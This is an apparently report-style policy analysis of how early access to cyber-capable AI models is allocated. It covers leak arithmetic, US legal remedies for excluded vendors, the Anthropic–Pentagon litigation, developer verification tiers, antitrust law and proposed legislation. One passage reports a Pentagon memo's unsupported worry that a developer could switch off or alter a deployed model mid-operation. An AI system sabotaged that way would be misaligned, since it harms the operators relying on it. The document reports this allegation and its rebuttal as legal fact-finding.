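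The assumption that every member is equally likely to leak is even less plausible. A member with a 5 per cent chance of leaking adds as much risk as about 51 members with a 0.1 per cent chance each. If that member replaced one of 50 members with a 0.1 per cent chance each, the total risk of a leak would rise from 4.9 to 9.5 per cent. Officials who wanted to prevent leaks would do better to find the high-risk member than to turn away 20 careful small vendors. Microsoft's tiers apply the same reasoning by giving less information, and giving it later, to members that might have to pass it on.

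### When outsiders find the same flaw

An embargo can also fail because somebody else discovers the flaw. On 7 May 2026, a researcher named Kim told linux-distros about Dirty Frag, a serious Linux flaw, and asked for five days of secrecy. Kim published the details less than four hours later because "an unrelated third party" had already released a working attack, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*. Nobody has identified the third party.

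AI makes it more likely that several people will independently find the same flaw. *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*, from the Linux news site LWN, describes maintainers receiving separate reports of the same flaw during an embargo. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said in May that most flaws found with AI were duplicates, according to Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in*.

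A shorter list does not reduce the chance that outsiders find the flaw themselves. If that chance is 2 per cent each day, it adds up to about 25 per cent over 14 days and about 13 per cent over seven. Halving the embargo therefore cuts the risk by almost 12 percentage points, while halving a 50-member list cuts the risk of a leak by only 2.4 points at the leak rate used above.

### Can rivals share a list fairly?

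The linux-distros list comes closest to treating competitors fairly. Its members learn of a flaw at the same time, and none may release a fix before the agreed date. Openwall, which runs the list, has no legal power over members, but it can stop sending them warnings, and other members have a reason to complain if a rival breaks the embargo.

The team that maintains the kernel, the core of Linux, treats everyone equally by giving nobody early notice. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, explained in May that otherwise "we will have to tell everyone about everything". The forum thread *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions* quotes him as adding that this is the only policy legal and government agencies would accept. Whoever finds a kernel flaw therefore has to warn the Linux distributions. If the finder doesn't, the distributions all learn of the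 flaw at the same time as attackers, which is fair to competing distributions but bad for their users.

A developer or government choosing who gets early access to an AI model could copy several of Openwall's rules, including the public applications and the published record of how long each embargo lasted. The rule against getting ahead of competitors would be harder to copy. An embargo notice describes one flaw and loses most of its value to members once everyone has the fix, but a model can keep finding new flaws throughout the early-access period. Two rivals admitted on the same day may also gain very different amounts, depending on their engineers and budgets.

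A shared release date would not remove that advantage. Linux distributions can all release a fix at the same time, but a vendor that found 300 flaws in its own product should not leave them open until its competitors catch up. Any restriction would have to apply to other uses of the model. Members could repair their software immediately but agree not to build new products with the model, or mention their access in sales pitches, until general release. Project Glasswing's terms already limited members to defensive work. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also check what members ask the model to do, whereas Openwall can't see what recipients do after reading an email.

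A developer that hosts its model can also contain some leaks more easily, because it can close an account that a member has misused, whereas nobody can take back a leaked description of a flaw. Theft of the model's weights would be far worse than either, because the thief could keep using the model to find new flaws.

Every flaw that members find also needs its own period of secrecy, unless they can fix it at once. Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, wrote in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams" (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). If each of the first 10,000 serious flaws that Project Glasswing found had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking before it was fixed, Anthropic and its partners should have expected about one leak.

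## Can an excluded company find out why, and appeal?

When a company fails to get early access to an AI model in the United States, nobody has to tell it why, and no official body hears appeals. By contrast, when somebody objects to a Linux distribution's application to join Openwall's list, the applicant can read the objection on a public mailing list. A company excluded from early access to an AI model can sue on several grounds, but each faces a serious obstacle, and courts usually take months to decide a case, while the head start lasts only weeks.

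### What section 5(c) blocks

Under section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, the order creates no right or benefit, "substantive or procedural", that anyone can enforce against the government. Protecting critical infrastructure is one of the order's stated aims, but if officials turned down a maker of hospital software that would obviously help to do this, the company could not sue them for misapplying the order.

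Most executive orders contain almost identical wording. It limits the rights people get from the order itself, but a president cannot use an order to cancel rights that come from Congress or the Constitution. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against the government, struck down an order by President Clinton that penalised federal contractors for permanently replacing striking workers, because the order conflicted with labour law. Section 5(b) of the AI order also requires officials to follow applicable law when they carry it out. An excluded company therefore has to base its case on a statute or the Constitution.

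### Asking for the records

A company needs to know what happened before it can sue over its exclusion. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, which agencies must release unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy asked four agencies on 7 August for records about the early-access system and sued them on 1 September after receiving none.

In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms of participation, the criteria for granting or withholding access, and the legal authority the government was relying on. It did not ask for the classified benchmark. It argued that excluded companies "cannot know why, or what they are missing out on". It wanted the records by 30 September because developers released new models every few weeks, and the information could be out of date before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

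The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government told Protect Democracy it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding every page.

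It did supply an index of those records. Twenty-eight of them are messages to developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest was sent the day before OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview and Anthropic brought back Mythos 5. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. This is the best evidence so far that developers propose customers and officials approve them. The index does not show whether officials rejected anyone.

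Some of the government's reasons for secrecy are stronger than others. A developer's customer list could well be confidential commercial information. The claim that the seven-page framework is a national security secret seems weaker, since a White House official reportedly acknowledged in August that it was unclassified. Officials can sometimes classify a document after somebody requests it, but they had already gone through this one with companies. The government also relied on a 2015 law that protects certain information companies share about cyber threats, but a customer list is not obviously that kind of information.

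The government identified only one record about its legal authority, a draft executive order from May. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. An excluded vendor could file its own request for messages that mention it, but would probably get the same answer.

### Is there a decision to challenge?

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a company ask a court to set aside an agency's action as unlawful or arbitrary. The action generally has to be final, meaning the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. But the developer formally chooses its early-access partners, so the government can say it made no decision.

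The index weakens that argument. If officials clear 20 of the 25 names a developer sends them, they have made something very like a decision about the other five. But if the developer never sent a vendor's name, the government has made no decision about that vendor. An excluded vendor would not know which had happened, and the developer has no general duty to tell it.

The government could also reply that the framework is voluntary, so the developer could lawfully have admitted the vendor anyway. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered a similar question in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced on social media that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that he had no power to order this, but the judge still treated the announcement as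 a final action, partly because the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly refusing contracts to companies that disobeyed. A vendor could argue that officials have similar power over developers. But Hegseth had issued an order, whereas the vendor would be challenging a message that only listed approved names.

Official clearance mattered more in late June, when export controls still applied to Mythos 5. An excluded company would still have struggled to challenge a decision in court, because Congress has exempted most decisions under the export-control statute from APA review. The company would have had to show that the Commerce Department went beyond the statute altogether. A Harvard Law Review essay gives some support for such a claim. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users linked to countries such as Russia and China, but its directive covered nearly all foreign nationals.

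A company also has to show that the government caused its loss and that a court could remedy it. Even if a judge ordered officials to clear a vendor, the developer could still refuse to give it access. A challenge to the whole framework might fail sooner. In August, the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by several states over directives on postal ballots because the disputed parts required nothing "of anyone outside the executive branch", according to *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (Otto, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because the AI framework involves private developers, but the government could argue that a voluntary framework binds only officials.

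An excluded company can still learn the reason for a decision by suing. In a case under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency normally has to give the court the documents it relied on. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its blacklisting only after it sued.

### A chance to see the evidence

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process, meaning a fair procedure. The leading security case is *Ralls v. CFIUS*. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon, some of them near airspace the Navy used. In 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that officials should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but that Ralls had no right to see classified evidence. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision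 itself, but the judges held that they could still review whether the procedure was fair.

Ralls already owned the wind-farm projects, but a company applying for early access owns nothing that officials could take away. A company that officials removed from the list would have a better claim. For example, MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that when the legal-technology company Legion sued over the June export controls, it said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5.

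An applicant might also have a claim if published rules required officials to admit every company that met certain conditions. Rules that let officials admit whomever they think suitable would not normally give applicants such a claim. A government that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its criteria vague.

Courts also protect companies from official labels that damage their reputation and cost them a legal right or status. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The label damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for some government contracts, so the Pentagon should have given it notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. A company refused early access would struggle to make this claim because refusals are normally private, and it cannot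 easily say that a refusal nobody knows about damaged its reputation.

### Deference on security

Judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials about national security. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned a worker at a submarine base who lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not decide whether the refusal was correct. It reasoned that the executive was responsible for predicting who might betray a secret, and that nobody had a right to a clearance. In the same year, however, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims, although the law gave the agency's director almost complete discretion over dismissals.

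Officials choosing trusted partners make a similar prediction when they ask which companies might leak a model. If they reject a vendor because of that risk, a judge will probably defer to them. A judge could more easily review a decision based on how many hospitals use the vendor's software, because checking that number requires no intelligence expertise. This gives officials who want to avoid review a reason to call every refusal a security judgement.

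### Pressure and retaliation

Officials might get a developer to exclude a company without putting anything in writing. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) shows when that is unlawful. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, pressed insurers to stop doing business with it and offered one of them leniency in return. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may try to persuade a private company, but they may not threaten it to punish somebody else's views.

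An excluded company could use *Vullo* even if the developer made the final choice. It would need evidence of a threat, and that evidence would probably be in private messages or telephone calls. Even if it won, it might not get compensation. An appeals court later held that Vullo herself was immune from a claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

If officials exclude a company directly, it can claim that they retaliated against it for its speech. It has to show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the exclusion would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the exclusion. The government can then try to prove that it would have excluded the company anyway.

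Neither claim helps against simple favouritism. Suppose officials exclude a vendor so that a friend's company can win its customers. The vendor has not been punished for its opinions, so it would have to argue that the government treated it differently from similar companies without a rational reason. Courts usually accept any plausible reason the government offers, and they are particularly wary of such claims when officials have broad discretion.

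### What happened when Anthropic sued

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has tested many of these arguments. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced his ban on dealings with military contractors. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Challenges to one of the designations had to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

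Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) temporarily blocked the measures before the court because they were probably retaliatory. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had apparently not called it a security risk until the dispute became public. In a memorandum explaining the designation, the Pentagon complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

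Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California went further in the final judgment of 27 August. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, denied it due process and misused the first of the two laws. The Pentagon's whole case rested on a four-page memorandum. An official who was negotiating with Anthropic wrote it after Hegseth announced the result, warning that the company could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to the deployed models, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if it had seen the memorandum first. An excluded vendor could make the same argument if, for example, officials had confused it with another company that had suffered a leak.

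The D.C. Circuit was much more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. A security vendor that had lost a few million dollars in sales would have an even weaker case under that comparison.

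On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The ruling only partly contradicts the one in California, because this case concerned a 2018 law that covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, while the law in the California case refers to an "adversary". But the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments, so the courts disagree about more than the wording of two statutes.

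*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticised the September ruling for increasing contractors' uncertainty. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, thought Lin had given too little weight to the military's need to rely on its suppliers. But *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

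On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

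Anthropic had unusually good evidence, including formal letters and public insults from the president, while a vendor left off a confidential list would have far less. Anthropic also estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, enough to justify two lawsuits. Even so, it has won in one court and lost in another.

### Two systems that hear complaints

The government already has review systems for other decisions that involve security or commercial secrets. A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and must decide within 100 days. If the company protests quickly enough, the contracting agency normally has to pause the contract until the GAO decides, although it can go ahead in urgent cases.

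In the 2024 financial year, the GAO upheld 61 of the 386 protests it decided on the merits, or 16 per cent. But about 52 per cent of protesters got some relief, according to its annual report to Congress, mostly because agencies corrected their own mistakes before a ruling. Relief often means only that the agency looks at the bids again, not that the protester wins the contract. Still, the figures suggest that a deadline and an outside reviewer can make officials check their work.

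The GAO also lets a company's outside lawyers apply to see a rival's bid and the agency's evaluation if they promise not to show them to their client. An excluded AI vendor can't normally use this system, however, because the government is not buying anything from the companies on an early-access list. The rule that delays a contract also wouldn't work well for such a list, since it could leave members' software unrepaired for up to 100 days.

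The no-fly list is closer in some ways, because the government makes a secret prediction about whether someone is dangerous. For years, travellers who complained got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied they were on the list. Thirteen people, all US citizens or permanent residents, challenged this in *Latif v. Holder*. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the procedure violated due process because it gave them no meaningful way to contest their status. That October the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list.

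Under the revised procedure, Americans who have been denied boarding can apply for redress, and the government then tells them whether they are on the no-fly list. It gives them an unclassified summary of its reasons when it thinks it safely can, so some receive only part of the reasons or none. They can reply in writing before the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes a final decision. In 2019 an appeals court held that this procedure was fair enough for the travellers who had continued the case.

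The system shows that officials can disclose a person's status and some of the reasons for it without publishing the whole secret list. But the travellers had a constitutional interest in travelling, and no court has recognised a similar interest in early access to an AI model.

### Weeks against months

Customers in OpenAI's June preview had a head start of about 12 days, and the first users of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had about 13. Few of these procedures could have produced an answer in that time.

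| Procedure | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Legion's lawsuit over the June export controls | Government lifted the controls, with no ruling | 7 days |
| Anthropic's California case | Temporary injunction | 17 days |
| Protect Democracy's request for records | Refusal | 84 days |
| GAO bid protest | Decision | Up to 100 days |
| Anthropic's California case | Judgment on most claims | 171 days |
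| Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case | Ruling against Anthropic | 200 days |
| *Latif v. Holder* | Ruling that the procedure was unfair | About 4 years |

An injunction as fast as Anthropic's would have come after a two-week head start had ended. It would have come with 39 of the 56 days left in the eight-week head start from the earlier illustration. If it had given the excluded vendor access immediately, it could have prevented about $4.8 million of the $6.9 million in lost sales. A judge can also issue an emergency order within days, but the vendor would need convincing evidence at once and might not know the list existed until the developer announced it.

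An excluded company's lawsuit can end once access is restored. Legion sued on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the Commerce Department's directive (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the suit once customers had access again, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The court never ruled on whether the directive was lawful.

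A vendor that expects to apply for access to later models has a better argument for continuing its lawsuit. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court heard a small company's complaint about contracts that other firms had already completed, because such contracts ended too quickly for a full lawsuit and the company would probably face the same problem again. In 2024 the Court ruled that the government could not end a case about the no-fly list simply by taking the traveller off it. The government also has to show that it is unlikely to repeat what it did.

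Those rulings could help an excluded vendor get fairer treatment for the next model, but not recover what it lost on the last one. The APA lets courts cancel unlawful decisions but not award damages, and suing individual federal officials for money is very difficult. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in its freedom-of-information case, argues that a late victory "cannot restore that opportunity" to inform people before they had to act. A vendor whose customers have signed three-year contracts with a rival would be in much the same position.

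## Would developers or an independent body choose more fairly than a government?

A developer that checks every applicant against published conditions would probably be fairer than the current federal arrangement, whose criteria are secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved in that direction since April, although they keep much discretion and sell products that compete with some applicants'. An independent agency might be fairer still when places are scarce, but Congress would have to create one.

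### How Anthropic chose Glasswing's members

In April Anthropic named 11 launch partners and described the other 40 or so members only as organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". It published no conditions for joining. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme, but the announcement gave other companies no way to apply. Those companies spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

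Four of the 11 partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. That is a conflict of interest, although a fair list would probably have included such large software companies anyway. Google competes with Anthropic as a developer, so Anthropic did not exclude all its rivals. Less obvious cases, such as two mid-sized vendors, only one of them a large Anthropic customer, would give better evidence of favouritism, but Anthropic has not published any refusals.

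When Anthropic expanded the list in June, it said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. It also required new members to meet security standards that it did not list. A company could guess from this whether it had a chance of joining, but could not check. Anthropic does not seem to have wanted to run such projects permanently, since its April announcement suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run them.

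### Applying for Claude Mythos 5.2

By November, companies could apply for access to the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as available to vetted organisations through two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security teams.

| Level | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
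|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity, a description of their security work and, for organisations, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test defences by attacking them | Proof of testing experience, plus stricter security | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test those systems, and a list of tasks the lower levels do not allow | None |

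These rules are much fairer to small companies than the April process was. A testing firm with no accreditation can still get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. However, meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the rules contain no provision for an appeal or an explanation.

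Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", but does not say whether officials can veto an applicant. In October it moved all existing Glasswing members to this level. If those members did not have to meet the new conditions, the ones that joined when there were no published criteria have kept an advantage over companies that apply now.

A refusal also harms a company less than it did in April. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so a refused vendor can still use it to review and patch its own code. The vendor cannot use it for work that the safeguards block, such as confirming that an attacker could exploit a flaw. But unlike a two-week head start, this disadvantage lasts as long as the vendor remains unapproved.

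### How OpenAI chose

OpenAI began with individual checks instead of a short list. It announced its access programme in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and in April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, and argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

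Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's policy of opening tools to verified users with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations. The two companies differed less on the most powerful tools, because OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, only to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is nearly as vague as the executive order's "secure innovation", and a vendor with thousands of customers will find it easier to meet. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though OpenAI says some may have it "as an exception". OpenAI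 does say that buying its products does not guarantee access.

A separate programme lets security companies use the models in work for their own customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 of these partners, including Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, and tells other companies where to find out about joining. Those three were also launch partners of Glasswing. Both developers may have had good reasons to choose them, but a small vendor gains little from being able to ask a second developer if both choose the same competitors over it.

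### When would competition law help?

American companies can generally choose their own customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies, prohibits a developer from refusing to supply a vendor only if the developer has or is close to getting monopoly power and the refusal helps it gain or keep that power by improper means.

The Supreme Court upheld such a claim in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains had stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, although the ticket had been profitable for years. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of the law and warned that forcing companies to share can discourage investment.

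A vendor refused by Anthropic can apply to OpenAI or Google, and a few months' lead over other developers is probably too short to count as a monopoly. The vendor's strongest antitrust claim would involve a product that competes with one the developer sells. Anthropic's Claude Security scans code for flaws and now runs on Mythos 5.2, and a vendor that wants to sell a similar scanner built on Mythos needs Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic became a monopolist and cut off a vendor it had supplied profitably, in order to win customers for Claude Security, the case would resemble *Aspen Skiing*. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this.

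Agreements to exclude a rival are legally riskier. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small shop accused a department store chain of getting appliance makers and distributors to agree not to supply the shop, and the Supreme Court held that such a boycott would be illegal. If several members of an early-access list jointly pressed a developer to exclude a competitor, they could face a similar claim. A deal between one member and one developer would be harder to challenge, because the Court ruled in 1998 that in such cases the excluded company must prove harm to competition, not only to itself.

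The same members could probably lobby officials to exclude the competitor without breaking competition law. Since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that ask the government for something that would hurt a rival. Letting the government choose would therefore remove one of the few legal protections an excluded vendor has.

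European law is stricter with dominant companies. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google could have abused its position by keeping a car-charging app off Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. Because Google had built the system for other companies to use, the app's maker did not have to prove that access was essential to competing. A dominant AI developer that publicly invites applications for early access might be in a similar position, although the court accepted that security can justify a refusal. In either jurisdiction, a case would probably take years.

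### The case for and against the executive branch

Government officials have the best claim to choose when the decision depends on public need, and they can put a water company ahead of a bank without losing a customer. But they have other dealings with the same developers, including the Pentagon's court fight with Anthropic and the commerce secretary's talks with Anthropic and OpenAI this summer.

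O'Brien reported that President Trump has suggested the government might own a stake in leading AI companies. If the government owned shares in OpenAI, it would profit when OpenAI's customers got a new model before Anthropic's did, so even an honest decision to delay Anthropic's model would look suspicious.

OpenAI opposes government selection as a permanent arrangement. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected that the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It was still working with the administration on "a repeatable process" for later models. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government's list was not a sustainable approach. This position also suited OpenAI commercially, because it wanted to sell the model to everyone, but the objection about defenders is sound.

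The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a sharper criticism on the day the preview began. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created a licensing system in practice and that "nobody knows what the requirements are", including the administration. The author was probably Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the foundation according to an introduction to his *The Future and Its Friends* (2025). The complaint is about the safety standards a model must meet before release, but companies that want to become trusted partners don't know the requirements for that either.

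The Center for American Progress would let the executive keep some of this power. It proposes that Congress allow officials to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule them.

Supporters of mandatory approval want the government to have more power than the voluntary framework gives it. In May 2023 Altman urged senators to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems, and later that year Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent licensing body. The best argument for mandatory approval is that a careless developer can ignore a voluntary framework. But these proposals dealt with which models or developers to approve, and a law could require approval of a model while still letting the developer choose its customers.

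### What a statutory agency could do

Congress could give an agency published rules, a duty to explain its decisions and a budget that does not depend on any developer. The FRONTIER Act is the bill closest to this. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

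As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations to assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks. These verifiers would have to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry. They would not review developers' customer lists, but Congress could give a similar body the job of choosing early users. Under the bill, each developer would hire its own verifier and might prefer an agreeable one, so Congress would need to change that arrangement for a body that chooses early users.

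Assessments by licensed verifiers could be slow to start under the bill. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after Commerce licensed a verifier to get their first assessment. If everyone used all the time allowed, the first assessments would come at least 18 months after the bill became law. By comparison, Anthropic announced four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026.

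Under the bill, a developer would have to publish a safety report before deploying a new model. It could postpone publication if it released the model confidentially for security reasons and sent the report to the Commerce Department. The report would describe the model but would not have to name its users, so a developer could still keep secret who had early access.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The secretary could limit use by "particular persons or categories of persons", and so decide who kept access in an emergency. Unlike the officials who acted against Anthropic in June, the secretary would have to apply a definition set by Congress and state the conditions for lifting the order. But the department that imposed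 the June controls would still hold the power. The bill's new under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary would appoint, could advise on an order but not block it.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another bill on the same day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) does not address early-access lists, but after a serious incident it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model or suspend particular users. The developer could ask the department to reconsider and then go to court, but the bill gives a suspended user no appeal.

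An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, dealt with access more directly. It would have let open-source maintainers get funding to find and fix flaws through controlled access to selected frontier models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same project, was still in two House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

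### Bodies run by the defenders

Banks, hospitals, power companies and water utilities already share warnings about attacks through information sharing and analysis centres. Staff at the hospital centre may know that hundreds of small hospitals depend on one obscure vendor, while Anthropic and the White House probably don't.

But members often pay for these centres and help govern them, so the largest members may have the most influence. Organisations that cannot afford to join may have none. The American centre for state and local governments began charging for membership in 2025 after it lost its federal funding. A vendor on a centre's board might also have to vote on a competitor's application.

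Competition law offers a limited check on this. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative expelled an office-supply shop without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this was not automatically illegal, but it might have been if the cooperative had controlled something its members' rivals needed to compete. A centre that only nominated organisations to a developer would face less legal risk than one that controlled every place. It could also tell developers about the obscure vendor without having to judge that vendor's competitors.

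### How Britain and the European Union get access

A government can test new models early without having any say in who uses them first. Britain's AI Security Institute tests them under voluntary agreements with developers. The US Commerce Department has added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

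Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate whether the developer is obeying the law or to investigate serious risks, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. However, the Act mostly covers models that developers have put on the European market, so this power is of little use when only a few American companies have access to a model.

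The EU therefore had to negotiate for Mythos like any other applicant. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those admitted in June. The Commission's power is also limited to its own evaluations, so it cannot choose which European hospitals or vendors get a model early.

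### Checking everyone instead of choosing

A developer could also admit everyone who passes an identity and security check. Anthropic's Defense Access comes close to this. Its approval also covers future models, so a company can pass the check months before a release and does not have to compete for a place in the first week.

Such a check will admit some attackers and reject some defenders. Suppose 200,000 people and organisations apply, roughly the scale of need Anthropic expects, and one in 1,000 is an attacker. If the check stops 95 per cent of the 200 attackers, ten get in. If it also wrongly rejects 2 per cent of honest applicants, about 4,000 defenders are left out. A list of 200 carefully chosen members might keep out those ten attackers too, but it would exclude more than 99 per cent of the defenders.

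Ten attackers may be tolerable if the developer can spot them and close their accounts. They would be much harder to accept with a model as capable as Mythos Preview was in April, before Anthropic had built adequate safeguards. Somebody still has to draw up a short list of users for such a model, at least for a few weeks.

Checking everyone would still leave some choices to make. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, and someone has to decide who receives them.

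### One vendor, five choosers

A hypothetical vendor has 30 employees, and its software runs in 400 rural hospitals. It has never bought anything from an AI developer, and its founder has publicly criticised the president.

| Who chooses | Why the vendor might get in | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with a private list | An attack on it could harm many patients | The developer has never heard of it |
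| Executive branch | The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals | An official dislikes the founder |
| Statutory agency | Its rules could give priority to vendors that serve hospitals | The agency does not exist yet |
| Hospital information-sharing centre | Staff know how many hospitals depend on it | A competitor sits on the board |
| Developer that checks everyone | It only has to pass the same test as others | It cannot yet meet the security requirements |

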